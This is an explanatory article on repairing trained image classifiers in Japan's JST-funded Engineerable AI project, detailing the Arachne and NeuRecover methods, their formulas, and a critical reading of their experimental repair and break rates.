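# Repairing trained neural networks in Japan's Engineerable AI project

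## What it means to repair a trained network, and what the eAI project set out to do

Engineerable AI (eAI) was a Japanese research project on ways to build and correct AI systems to order, with the kind of control that engineers expect over other software. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body, funded it. Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, led it until it ended in March 2025. One part of the project dealt with repair, which means taking a neural network that already works fairly well and correcting chosen errors by changing a few of the numbers inside it, without fully retraining it. The networks are mostly image classifiers, which choose one label for a picture from a fixed list.

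### Training, retraining and side effects

An image classifier is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer receives numbers x from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights w, adds a constant b, and passes the result, o = wx + b, through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The last layer produces one score per label, and the label with the highest score is the answer. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. During training, a program runs labeled images through the network, and a loss function L measures how far the scores fall from the correct label. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

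w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w

Here the gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that one weight changes, and α sets the step size. An epoch is one pass through all the training images.

The same weight can affect the scores for pedestrians, cyclists and buses, so a training step that helps with one image also slightly changes the scores of many others. This hardly matters during training, because the aim is a low average loss. It matters later, when engineers have tested the network, found that it too often mistakes pedestrians for something else, and want to change only that. They usually collect more pictures of pedestrians, add them to the data and retrain the network, which leaves every weight free to change. The result is often not what they wanted, because millions of weights end up "shuffled", the word used in NII's press release on the project, *Techniques for Effectively and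 Efficiently Mitigating Risks* (2023).

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, measured how retraining changes which images a network classifies correctly. They trained a small eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On 10,000 test images, it got 7,458 right and 2,542 wrong. They then trained it again with additional images, including some it had misclassified. The retrained network got 38.1% of the old failures right, about 970 images, and 11.1% of the old successes wrong, about 825 images. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 76.0%, which reflects the net gain of about 145 images but does not show that the result changed for nearly 1,800.

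Some of this churn happens without any attempt to fix the network. Between the ninth and tenth epochs of ordinary training, with no new data, the same kind of network began misclassifying about 734 test images it had got right, and got right about 907 it had misclassified. Tokui and colleagues also retrained from scratch instead of continuing from the finished weights, so they were comparing two separately trained networks. This was the worst case among the nine combinations of network and dataset they tried. On a set of traffic signs, retraining broke only 1.1% of what the small network had got right. Retraining raised accuracy in all nine combinations, so it is a good way to get a better network on average.

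Retraining looks less effective when it targets a specific kind of error. The same team retrained the small network to fix one type of misclassification, cats labeled as dogs. The network then got 35.9% of those failures right, but it got 12.7% of its former successes wrong, and accuracy over the whole test set fell by about half a percentage point.

### An idea from program repair

In ordinary software, too, a fix in one place can break something in another. Software engineers call the new failure a regression. In a neural network, a regression is an input that the original network got right and the changed version gets wrong. Engineers also use automated program repair tools, which search for fixes by machine. A common type, called "generate and validate", starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which fail. The tool first ranks parts of the code by how strongly the test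 results link them to the failures, a step called fault localization. It then generates candidate changes to the suspect parts and runs the tests on each one. It keeps a candidate if failing tests now pass and passing tests still do.

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) applied this scheme to neural networks. Inputs that the network gets wrong (negative inputs) take the place of failing tests, and inputs that it gets right (positive inputs) take the place of passing ones. Fault localization picks out a few suspect weights instead of suspect lines. A patch is a list of new values for those weights, which is simpler to search over than program text.

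Sohn and colleagues object that retraining comes with no guarantee. The loss usually reflects overall accuracy, so retraining may leave the original error in place and may break behavior that was correct. This is fair, but searching for a patch gives no guarantee either. The search is partly random, and it checks each patch only against the inputs chosen for the check. A patch that preserves correct behavior on a sample of positive inputs can still cause errors on images outside the sample. Sohn and colleagues offered the method as a complement to training, a way to patch a network until someone can retrain it properly. They did not expect it to help where the network's structure is wrong for the task.

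Repairing a network is also less like repairing code than the shared vocabulary suggests. A programmer writes a bug, whereas a classifier's errors emerge from training and everyone expects some of them. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether it makes sense to call such errors evidence of a fault in the network at all. A program can pass every test in its suite, but in practice a trained network does not, as *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes. A patch for a network therefore nearly always fixes some errors and introduces others, and someone has to weigh the two.

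### When a repair pays for itself

Two rates do most of that work. The repair rate is the share of negative inputs that the changed network gets right. The break rate is the share of positive inputs that it gets wrong. Write N₋ for the number of negative inputs and N₊ for the number of positive ones. The change then wins repair rate × N₋ images and loses break rate × N₊ images, and accuracy rises only if

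repair rate × N₋ > break rate × N₊

A network with 90% accuracy on 10,000 images classifies 9,000 correctly (N₊) and 1,000 incorrectly (N₋). A repair rate of 10% fixes 100 of the incorrect ones. If the break rate is 1%, the repair also breaks 90 of the correct ones, and accuracy rises to 90.1%. If the break rate is 2%, it breaks 180, and accuracy falls to 89.2%. Accuracy stays the same at a break rate of about 1.1%.

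Equivalently, the repair rate divided by the break rate must exceed N₊/N₋. This threshold rises with accuracy, from 9 for the 90% network to 99 for a network with 99% accuracy. At 99%, a patch that fixes a tenth of the remaining errors can break only about one correct answer in a thousand. The CIFAR-10 network above was less accurate, with a threshold of only 2.9, which is why retraining could break 11.1% of its correct answers and still raise its overall accuracy.

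The condition needs to be applied with care because it counts all the negative inputs, while the repair rate for a patch aimed at one type of misclassification usually covers only that type. Repairing 40% of 200 cat images fixes 80, but a break rate of 1% on 9,000 positive inputs breaks 90, which cancels the gain unless the patch also fixes other errors.

More seriously, the condition treats all errors as equal. A central point of Ishikawa's (2023) slides on the project, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, is that an average such as "at least 85% correct" does not make a system safe or reliable, because users need fewer errors of particular dangerous kinds. Accuracy also doesn't measure the extra work that regressions create. In safety work, as Tokui and colleagues point out, engineers go through the failures and explain to others why each is acceptable. Every regression means more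 of this work, even when overall accuracy has improved.

### The project and its results

JST funded eAI under grant JPMJMI20B8, in the "Super Smart Society (Society 5.0)" area of its Mirai program. The project's official name is the title of its JST web page, *Engineerable AI Techniques for Practical Applications of High-Quality Machine Learning-based Systems*. The full project ran from 1 January 2021 to 31 March 2025, according to JST's final report, *終了報告書（本格研究）*.

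An exploratory phase preceded the full project, from 15 November 2018 to 31 December 2020. JST's evaluation of that phase, *未来社会創造事業 探索加速型探索研究 事後評価結果*, records that three smaller JST studies merged during 2020 and that Ishikawa took over from Nobukazu Yoshioka as leader for the full project. JST's report on the exploratory phase, *終了報告書（探索研究）*, describes a first trial in which the team adapted program repair to a deep learning model and improved its recognition of a chosen kind of object while limiting the decline for other kinds.

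The full project applied its methods to medicine and transport. The medical work aimed to help doctors detect rare, atypical lesions. Hospitals cannot supply the large collections of images of these lesions that deep learning normally needs, so this work was mainly about building networks from little data. Repair was part of the transport work, which aimed to make perception safer for automated driving. Safety engineers in that field assess how severe the consequences of each type of error are, and in what situations, and then reduce the risks that are too large. They cannot really work this way if they cannot reduce one type of error without affecting the others, and NII gave that as the reason for pursuing controlled repair.

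NII led the project. Its partners were Hokkaido University, Kyushu University, the University of Tokyo, Waseda University and the Institute of Science Tokyo, where Kenji Suzuki led the small-data work. The National Cancer Center and Keio University collected and prepared medical data. Researchers from the electronics company Fujitsu worked with NII on repair. NII counts them as part of the project, although JST's final report does not list Fujitsu among the research groups.

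The project reported that both trials succeeded. For rare lesions in two major cancers, the team at least halved the number of cases that conventional AI missed. For driving, JST reports that the team used 16 measures of different misclassifications and improved at least half of them while keeping within the necessary constraints, so as many as eight may not have improved. JST's evaluators gave the project an A, "excellent", in *未来社会創造事業 探索加速型本格研究 事後評価結果*.

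It is less clear what the project left in usable form. At the mid-project review in 2022, the plan was to combine the techniques in a support tool for AI developers, according to JST's *探索加速型 第2次ステージゲート評価結果について*. By the end, the team had assembled a framework of methods that combined know-how and tools, and start-ups for both fields were planned or already existed. But the evaluators still listed preparing and spreading practical tools among the next steps, and neither their assessment nor the final report mentions a publicly available repair tool.

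### Who did what

The repair work had three strands. In one, Ishikawa's group at NII worked on repair by error type, which led to DistrRep, a method that searches for a separate fix for each type and merges the fixes according to risk. In another, Fujitsu and NII worked on avoiding regressions and developed NeuRecover, which uses the network's training history to determine which weights to leave unchanged. The two later tried a simplified version of NeuRecover on a company's images of cars.

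Researchers at Kyushu University, led by Lei Ma and Jianjun Zhao, went beyond adjusting a few weights. *DeepRepair* (2020) retrains the network on altered images. It uses style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the look of another, to add the noise or blur of failing images to ordinary training images. In tests on 15 kinds of image corruption, it beat every rival method of altering the data on the weakest of three networks. On stronger networks, an existing method, AugMix, did slightly better for several kinds of corruption, such as snow and motion blur. *ArchRepair* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes the network's structure as well as its weights. It finds the block of layers with the most suspicious neurons, searches for new operations to connect the layers inside it, and then tunes the weights. The paper reports an average gain of 3.9 percentage points on clean images,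 which matches the average for its four networks on CIFAR-10 alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection, the average gain was 0.6 points, and on one network all seven methods compared, including ArchRepair, lowered accuracy. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they do not show how many correct answers each method made wrong.

Arachne came from outside the project, in a paper by Jeongju Sohn, Sungmin Kang and Shin Yoo. The 2019 version lists all three at KAIST, a university in Daejeon, South Korea, and a later version lists Sohn at the University of Luxembourg. The eAI researchers built on the published method and used it as the baseline to beat. Its code was not public at the time, so Tokui and colleagues reimplemented it from the paper's description. The poor results for Arachne in their comparison are, strictly, results for that reimplementation.

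## Arachne: searching for new values of a few weights

Arachne has two versions, which share a plan but differ at nearly every step. Sohn, Kang and Yoo described the first in a 2019 preprint, *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Sohn and colleagues described the second in a journal article published in May 2023, with a more developed algorithm and far more experiments.

### Choosing the weights

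Even a small classifier has tens of thousands of weights, too many to search over, so the journal version first computes two numbers for each one. Gradient loss is the size of ∂L/∂w, the same gradient that training uses, and it measures how strongly the error depends on the weight. Forward impact measures how much the weight contributes to the network's answer. For a weight w_ij that connects neuron i in one layer to neuron j in the next,

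forward impact = (o_i · w_ij / Σ_l o_l · w_lj) × ∂O/∂o_j

Here o_i is the average output of neuron i, so the fraction is the share of neuron j's input that arrives through this one weight. The second factor is the rate at which the final output O changes with the output of neuron j. The gradient and the influence both matter because a weight can have a large gradient but little influence on the answer. The search would then have to change that weight drastically to correct anything, which is more likely to disturb the network's answers for other images.

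A weight that matters equally for every image is a poor place for a patch. Arachne therefore computes both numbers twice, once on the negative inputs and once on an equally large random sample of positive inputs, and combines them:

score = value on negative inputs / (1 + value on positive inputs)

The added 1 prevents division by zero. It also makes the comparison less sensitive to small values, since dividing by 1.01 instead of 1.001 barely changes the result. The positive inputs therefore affect the choice only where their values are fairly large.

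Each weight now has two scores, and Arachne keeps the weights on the Pareto front, which are those that no other weight beats on both scores. Suppose weight A scores 0.9 for gradient loss and 0.2 for forward impact, B scores 0.5 and 0.6, C scores 0.4 and 0.5, and D scores 0.1 and 0.8. C is dropped because B beats it on both scores, while A, B and D stay. This method avoids having to decide how much each score should count relative to the other, but the user cannot set the number of weights selected. In the main experiments, that number averaged between 8 and 14.

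### Searching for new values

Arachne searches for a good patch for the chosen weights using differential evolution, which improves a pool of candidates over many generations. It begins with 100 candidates and draws each value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of all the weights in the same layer, rather than starting from the weight's trained value.

For each candidate X, the search picks three others at random, X₁, X₂ and X₃, and builds a trial candidate V:

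v_i = x₁,i + F · (x₂,i − x₃,i)

F is a random number between 0.5 and 1, drawn again in each generation. The formula applies to each position in the list with probability 0.7, and always to at least one. V copies its other values from X. V replaces X if V's fitness is at least as high. Because the steps come from differences between candidates, they shrink as the pool converges. The search ends after 100 generations, or sooner if the best candidate has not changed for ten.

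The fitness function gives each input a score of 1 if the patched network classifies it correctly, and 1/(1 + loss) if it does not. A wrong answer with a loss of 3 scores 0.25, and one with a loss of 1 scores 0.5, so the search gets credit for coming closer. The fitness of a patch is

fitness = (sum of scores on positive inputs) + α × (sum of scores on negative inputs)

The balance parameter α sets how much fixing a negative input counts relative to breaking a positive one. If the losses on wrong answers are similar, α = 10 means that one fix makes up for ten breakages. A search for the highest accuracy would use α = 1. Sohn and colleagues chose 10 as the default, in line with earlier work on program repair, so the method by design accepts patches that lower accuracy.

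### How the 2019 version differed

The preprint used particle swarm optimization instead. Each candidate is a particle with a position x, which is its list of weight values, and a velocity v:

v ← χ · [v + U(0, φ) · (p_l − x) + U(0, φ) · (p_g − x)]

x ← x + v

Here p_l is the best position this particle has found so far, and p_g is the best that any particle has found. U(0, φ) stands for random numbers between 0 and φ, so each particle moves toward both positions by a random amount. The constant χ, about 0.73 with the preprint's φ of 4.1, keeps the particles from diverging.

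This version changed weights only in the last layer, and it chose them from the failing inputs alone. It took the weights with the largest gradient loss, 20 for each failing input, computed forward impact simply as o_i · w_ij, and kept the Pareto front, usually about five weights. There was no α. The fitness was

(N_patched + 1)/(Loss(negative) + 1) + (N_intact + 1)/(Loss(positive) + 1)

where N_patched counts the negative inputs that the patch fixes and N_intact the positive inputs that stay correct.

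Patches that break nothing in a small sample can still lower accuracy on other inputs. Sohn and colleagues took a fully trained CIFAR-10 network and tried to fix 20 errors one after another, checking each patch against 200 positive inputs. Fifteen attempts succeeded, and none of those broke any input in the sample, but accuracy on separate validation images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%.

They also compared Arachne with retraining on the same handful of images, trying to stop a deliberately undertrained CIFAR-10 network from labeling cats as dogs. Arachne fixed about 106 test images and broke 98, and most of the changes involved cats and dogs. Retraining fixed 549 and broke 452, spread over all ten classes, so it gained more accuracy but changed far more of the network's behavior.

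Results for "Arachne" in later papers can therefore refer to either of two rather different algorithms. One can choose weights in any layer and uses positive inputs when choosing them. The other does neither, so the two may behave quite differently.

### Planted faults and random errors

For the journal version, Sohn and colleagues tested fault localization on faults whose location they knew. They added random noise to a single weight until at least 0.1% of test answers changed, then used each method to rank the weights from most to least suspect. They repeated this 30 times for each of three datasets and scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, which is 1 when the altered weight comes first and about 0.5 for a random order. Arachne scored 0.995 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 1.000 on German traffic signs. Ranking by gradient loss alone scored 0.988, 0.924 and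 1.000 on the same datasets.

These scores look better than they are. The Fashion-MNIST network has about 79,000 weights, so if the ranking covers all of them, a score of 0.995 means that about 400 weights rank ahead of the planted one on average, and Arachne changes only about eight. The planted weight was also chosen from those with an above-average gradient, which favors methods that use gradients. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that real errors rarely come from one weight.

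The next experiment used real errors. In each of 30 runs, Arachne tried to repair a randomly chosen tenth of a network's test errors, regardless of type.

| Dataset | Repair rate, targeted errors | Repair rate, all errors | Break rate | Net change in correct images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8% | 7.4% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.7% | 4.2% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| Traffic signs | 13.0% | 6.9% | 0.7% | +7.5 |

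The article's text gives the CIFAR-10 break rate as 0.3%, but its results table gives 3.1%. Only the table's figure can be right. The network classified about 7,250 test images correctly and 2,750 incorrectly, so a repair rate of 7.4% over all errors fixes about 204. A break rate of 3.1% breaks about 225, for a net loss of roughly 20, which is close to the reported 14, allowing for rounding. A break rate of 0.3% would break only about 22 and leave a net gain of about 180. The error in the text makes the side effects look ten times smaller than they were.

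Choosing weights by gradient loss alone repaired more of the targeted CIFAR-10 errors (13.6%), but caused a net loss of 103 correct images. Choosing them at random repaired hardly any errors and produced a net gain of nine correct images. Forward impact therefore seems to limit the damage, but Arachne is of little use on a random mix of errors. Sohn and colleagues suggest that the repair effort is spread too thin when the errors have little in common.

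### One type of error at a time

Arachne does better when it targets a single misclassification type. Sohn and colleagues targeted the 30 most frequent types in each dataset, one by one. They built each patch with half of the test images and measured it on the other half. On CIFAR-10, the repair rate on unseen images averaged 88% of the rate on the images used to build the patch for the ten most frequent types, and 79% for all 30. On Fashion-MNIST, the figures were 76% and 71%. These averages leave out the types where the patch fixed nothing. There were none of these for CIFAR-10, three for Fashion-MNIST and five for traffic signs. The traffic-sign results were erratic, probably because even the most frequent type provided only about 17 errors to learn from.

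The most frequent error on CIFAR-10 was again mistaking cats for dogs, with about 104 cases in each half. The patch removed 83% of these errors in the half used to build it and 71%, or 74 errors, in the unseen half. With α at 10, accuracy on unseen cats rose by about 40 percentage points, but accuracy on dogs fell by about 37. Each half contains roughly 500 pictures of each animal, so the network got about 200 more cats right and 185 more dogs wrong.

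The patched network had become much more likely to answer "cat", but not much better at telling cats from dogs. More than half of the newly correct cats cannot have come from the targeted error, since that error fell by only 74. With α at 1 the effect nearly vanished, with cats gaining 5.7% and dogs losing 3.8%. The preprint acknowledges this, describing a patch as a shift in the network's priorities rather than new learning. Such a shift can be useful if one error is much more dangerous than its opposite, but it has little obvious use for cats and dogs.

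### Apricot and later comparisons

Sohn and colleagues compared Arachne with an earlier method, Apricot, on the three most frequent error types of each of five networks. Apricot trains extra copies of a network on parts of the training data. It then moves the original's weights toward those of the copies that get an input right and away from those of the copies that get it wrong, training the network further between adjustments. Arachne repaired 61.3% of the targeted errors on unseen images, while Apricot repaired 10.2%. For the most frequent error, Arachne took 2 to 23 minutes and Apricot about 1.5 to 9.6 hours.

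Apricot, however, was built to improve overall accuracy, so Sohn and colleagues modified it to adjust weights only in response to the targeted error. To save time, they also cut its additional training from 20 epochs to five and stopped it after 100 batches without improvement. The modified Apricot changed nothing on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks, which accounts for much of the gap. On clothing and traffic signs, the two methods mostly performed alike. On the third CIFAR-10 network, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.4% to as much as 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to between 74.0% and 75.3%. Arachne lowered test accuracy in 13 of the 15 cases overall.

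Arachne's results were more mixed in an independent comparison. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 methods under one setup, without singling out one type of error. On handwritten digits, Apricot repaired over 70% of the errors and Arachne 12.7%, though Apricot needed almost 14 hours and Arachne just over a minute. On a harder version of CIFAR-10, in which some pictures lack color, Arachne was slightly ahead, repairing 4.3% of the errors against Apricot's 2.6%. Apricot damaged a 1,000-class ImageNet network so badly that the study counted Apricot as unusable there. Arachne had little effect on that network. In nearly eight hours it repaired 0.34% of the errors, or about 24 images out of 25,000, and caused errors on about 28 images that the network had classified correctly.

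One reason for the weak results on large networks may be that the Pareto front contains too few weights. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) applied Arachne to vision transformers, a newer kind of image classifier, on 18 sets of targeted errors. Arachne chose 11 weights on average, out of several million in the layer under repair, and had a repair rate of 17.1% and a break rate of 0.2%. RepTran, their own method, changes 472 weights and had a repair rate of 74.7% and a break rate of 1.5%. Most of the difference disappeared when they had Arachne choose 472 weights too, by averaging its two scores instead of taking the Pareto front. This suggests that the two scores can identify useful weights even in a kind of network that Sohn and colleagues did not test.

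The larger repairs also broke correct answers. For the most frequent confusion in CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset, RepTran fixed about 20 of 21 errors and broke about 80 of 9,100 correct answers. In the same experiments, varying α between 1 and 10 made no significant difference, which seems to contradict the cat and dog results. This is probably because RepTran's fitness function divides each sum by the number of inputs in it. With 19 negative inputs and about 9,000 positive ones, each error already counts as much as several hundred correct answers when α is 1, so the search strongly favors fixing errors throughout this range.

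### A biased gender classifier

Sohn and colleagues suggest that a natural use for this kind of trade is making a model fairer. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female on a dataset in which only 22% of the pictures show women, and it misclassified women far more often than men. They ran Arachne with 18 misclassified women as the negative inputs and α set to 2. On the test data, the error rate for women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, while the rate for men rose from 2.7% to 5.6%.

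The gap between the two groups shrank from 10.5 points to 5.9, mostly because the patched classifier did worse on men. If the test pictures have the same mix of men and women as the whole dataset, it misclassified about six more men for each additional woman it got right, and total error rose from about 5% to 7%. With α at 2, the fitness function should not reward a trade close to six to one, so the damage probably carried over to new faces better than the repairs did. Someone who cares only about equal error rates might still accept the result. But a simpler way to make the same kind of trade with a two-class classifier is to require more certainty before it answers "male". Sohn and colleagues did not compare the patch with this method.

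Their figures for this case are also inconsistent. In the introduction, accuracy on women rises to 88.8%, which would be an error of 11.2% rather than 11.5%. In the section on training, the original accuracy on men is 98.24%, an error of 1.8% rather than 2.7%. In the results section, the error on women is described as eight times that on men, which roughly fits 1.8% but not 2.7%. Some of the inconsistency may come from mixing figures for the whole test set with figures for half of it. If 1.8% is the right starting point, the patch tripled the error on men.

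The last experiment applied Arachne to text instead of images, using a network that classifies tweets about airlines as positive, neutral or negative. The patch reduced the number of negative tweets misclassified as neutral, including among unseen tweets. It tended to correct errors on tweets that human labelers had labeled confidently, so the remaining errors were more often on ambiguous tweets.

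### Predicting what a patch will fix or break

If the same sorts of images break repeatedly, engineers could estimate the damage before attempting a repair. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues tested this in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks* (2023), using the version of Arachne with differential evolution. They trained one network on each of CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs, then repaired each network's three most frequent error types one at a time, producing nine patched networks. For every test image, they recorded four numbers from the original network: how evenly its probability was spread over the labels, the gap between the most probable label and the second, the probability of the correct label, and the loss. They then trained simple statistical classifiers to predict from these numbers which images a patch would fix or break.

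Breaks were easier to predict than repairs, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.931 against 0.768. The images that broke were mostly ones the original network had classified correctly but without much certainty. The errors that were not repaired were mostly ones where it had been confidently wrong. This fits the cat and dog case, where a patch moves the boundary between two classes and changes the classification of the images nearest to it. The difficulty of repairing confident errors is a safety concern, because a system is least likely to catch those errors by other means.

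These scores overstate how close the predictors are to practical use. Ishimoto and colleagues pooled the images from all nine patches before splitting them into training and test data, so the experiment does not show whether a predictor works on a network or error type it was not trained on. They also balanced the data so that half of the images were broken, and 85% of the predictor's warnings were then correct. Broken images are rare in practice, and if a patch breaks 1% of the positive inputs, only about one in twenty of the same predictor's warnings would be correct. Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues returned to the problem in a later journal article, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks*.

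## NeuRecover: using training history to avoid breaking what works

The 2019 version of Arachne looks only at failing inputs when it chooses weights, so it can pick a weight that many correct answers also depend on. Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover to avoid this and presented it in 2022 at SANER, a software engineering conference. NeuRecover uses copies of the network's weights saved after every training epoch. Some earlier copies get images right that the finished network gets wrong. Tokui and colleagues assumed that such errors are relatively easy to undo, and that the saved copies also help identify which weights to leave alone.

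### Choosing weights from two points in training

NeuRecover compares the finished network with the copy from k epochs earlier, where k was 1 in the experiments. It runs both on a set of images held back from training and picks out two groups. Lost inputs are those that the earlier copy got right and the finished network gets wrong, and gained inputs are the reverse.

NeuRecover then computes five numbers for each weight in the fully connected layers, the layers in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. One is the change in the weight between the two copies. The others are its gradient loss and forward impact, in the simple 2019 form, measured once on the lost inputs and once on the gained ones. Ranking the weights by each number and keeping the top N_g from each ranking gives five sets, which combine as follows:

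W_localized = (B_lost ∩ F_lost ∩ W_diff) \ (B_gained ∩ F_gained)

B stands for the sets ranked by gradient loss, F for those ranked by forward impact, and W_diff for the weights that changed most. ∩ keeps only the weights in both sets, and \ removes the weights in the second set from the first.

Suppose weights A, B, C and D all changed a lot in the last epoch. A and B strongly affect the lost inputs on both measures, but B also strongly affects the gained ones. NeuRecover selects only A, because changing B might break the gained inputs again, and C and D have little effect on the lost ones.

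The lost and gained inputs show a rather small part of the network's behavior. In the nine networks that Tokui and colleagues trained for ten epochs, lost inputs made up 7% to 41% of the test errors, and gained inputs made up 1% to 12% of the correct answers. The earlier copy also got the rest of the failed inputs wrong, so comparing the two copies gives no direct evidence about which weights caused those errors.

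### A new fitness function

The search for new values uses particle swarm optimization, as in the 2019 Arachne, with 200 particles and at most 100 rounds. Tokui and colleagues changed the fitness function, however, because the old one added up raw numbers of images. With 1,000 negative inputs and 200 positive ones, and leaving the loss terms aside, a patch that fixed 300 errors and broke all 200 correct answers would have scored better than no patch at all. The new function uses shares:

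fitness = (N_patched/|I_neg| + 1)/(Loss(negative) + 1) + α · (N_intact/|I_pos| + 1)/(Loss(positive) + 1)

Here |I_neg| and |I_pos| are the numbers of negative and positive inputs in the search. In the same example, the patch now gains 0.3 for the fixes and loses 1 for the breakages when α is 1. Because α multiplies the positive inputs, raising it gives more weight to avoiding breakages, whereas raising α in the later Arachne gives more weight to making fixes. Tokui and colleagues set α to 1 for general repair and 5 for repairing one type of error.

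Arachne also draws the positive inputs for its search at random, while NeuRecover takes those with the largest error first. The network classifies these high-error images correctly but only just, so they lie close to the boundary between two classes. If a patch doesn't break them, it probably won't break images that the network classifies with more certainty. The later finding that Arachne mostly breaks such uncertain images supports this choice.

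### Repairing errors of any type

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover on traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using an eight-layer network and two deeper standard ones, VGG16 and VGG19, for each dataset. They trained each network for 5 and for 10 epochs, giving 18 settings. For each setting, they split the training images into five parts, trained on four, used the fifth for repair and measured the result on separate test images. They planned to repeat this five times with a different part for repair each time, but ran only four rounds because of a defect in their code and a lack of time.

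The table gives repair and break rates, in percent, for the networks trained for ten epochs.

| Dataset and network | Original accuracy | NeuRecover, repair / break | Arachne, repair / break | Retraining, repair / break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8-layer | 96.2 | 13.4 / 1.7 | 9.7 / 0.7 | 45.7 / 1.1 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 89.7 | 18.1 / 1.7 | 8.5 / 1.2 | 29.9 / 2.0 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | 53.8 | 8.5 / 9.2 | 13.1 / 27.1 | 12.3 / 7.1 |
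| CIFAR-10, 8-layer | 74.6 | 6.0 / 5.0 | 13.0 / 13.9 | 38.1 / 11.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 80.9 | 16.7 / 4.1 | 10.9 / 3.8 | 36.2 / 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 57.7 | 8.6 / 8.8 | 18.4 / 38.2 | 13.8 / 6.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8-layer | 90.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 | 16.5 / 5.6 | 35.2 / 3.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 91.1 | 15.1 / 1.3 | 5.7 / 0.5 | 30.8 / 2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 83.9 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 26.3 / 20.5 | 19.7 / 2.2 |

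NeuRecover could do far less damage than Arachne, as it did with a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10. The original network got about 5,774 test images right and 4,226 wrong. Arachne fixed about 780 images and broke about 2,200, so accuracy fell from 57.7% to 43.5%. NeuRecover fixed about 365 and broke about 507, so accuracy fell to 56.3%, which was still worse than leaving the network unrepaired.

Tokui and colleagues report that NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and in some cases less than a tenth. Its break rate was below a quarter of Arachne's in nine of the 18 settings and below a tenth in three. But in two of those three, it hardly changed anything. On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network trained for five epochs, for example, it fixed about six of the 3,200 misclassified images and broke about six others. Arachne had the lower break rate in six of the 18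 settings, including four of the six traffic-sign settings.

In every setting, whichever of the two methods repaired more also broke more. A low break rate may therefore only mean that a method repaired less, so accuracy is a fairer comparison because it counts both fixes and breakages. NeuRecover left the network more accurate than Arachne did in 16 of the 18 settings. However, it improved on the original network's accuracy in only seven settings, by at most 0.4 percentage points, while Arachne improved on it in one.

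Retraining did better still on this task, repairing more errors than NeuRecover in all nine settings in the table and breaking fewer correct answers in three of them. On the eight-layer traffic-sign network, retraining fixed about 217 errors and broke about 130 correct answers, while NeuRecover fixed about 64 and broke about 204. Tokui and colleagues recommend retraining when any improvement is welcome and some regressions are acceptable. They suggest that retraining does well because it can fix whichever errors are easiest. Their networks had also trained only briefly, so they had plenty left to learn.

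### Repairing one type of error

The second experiment targeted only one type of error in each dataset. On CIFAR-10 this was cats labeled as dogs, and on Fashion-MNIST it was shirts labeled as T-shirts. The experiment left out the traffic-sign dataset, which had too few errors of any one type.

NeuRecover's break rate was between 0.2% and 2.0% in the six settings, and never more than a quarter of retraining's. But it repaired only 2% to 12% of the target errors, compared with 9% to 36% for retraining and 9% to 70% for Arachne. Much of Arachne's damage was again in the opposite class, where it made the network misclassify dogs and T-shirts that it had got right.

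To check whether NeuRecover broke less only because it did less, we can divide the number of target errors each method fixed by the number of correct answers it broke. NeuRecover fixed 0.2 to 0.5 target errors per correct answer broken, against 0.1 to 0.2 for retraining. Its ratio was better than retraining's in all six settings and better than Arachne's in five. NeuRecover therefore better suits someone who cares about one type of error and has to justify every regression, provided that a small repair is enough.

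It may be too small. On Fashion-MNIST with VGG16, NeuRecover fixed about five of 243 target errors and broke about 25 correct answers. The number of correct answers still rose by about 14, so the patch must have fixed around 38 errors in total, most of them outside the 243 targets.

The count of target errors is a little unclear. It is 448 for the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, but the test set has only 1,000 cats, and a network with 75% accuracy is unlikely to have mistaken nearly half of them for dogs. The count may include every misclassified cat, in which case the repair rates do not measure the cat-to-dog error alone.

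### How much the training history contributes

Tokui and colleagues separately tested some of the differences between NeuRecover and Arachne on the nine networks trained for ten epochs. When they stopped excluding the weights that affect gained inputs, the break rate rose in seven networks and fell in two, which supports protecting recent gains. The evidence is weaker for requiring that a weight must have changed a lot. Dropping this requirement raised the break rate in five networks and lowered it in the other four, and accuracy was higher without it on all three CIFAR-10 networks.

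The fitness function made a much larger difference. When Tokui and colleagues put Arachne's function back into NeuRecover, break rates rose to between 9% and 35% in seven of the nine networks. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the break rate rose from 4.1% to 18.7% and the accuracy loss rose from 0.1 to 8 points. With the old function, NeuRecover broke more correct answers than Arachne in five of the nine networks, even though it still used the training history to choose weights.

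Much of the advantage over Arachne therefore seems to come from scoring patches by shares, which needs no training history. It is unclear from the experiments how much the history adds, because Tokui and colleagues do not report combining the new fitness function with Arachne's way of choosing weights, or with a choice based on ordinary failures and successes.

Another reason for caution is that the NeuRecover team used their own reimplementation of the 2019 version of Arachne as the baseline. The later version of Arachne already addresses part of the problem that NeuRecover was meant to solve.

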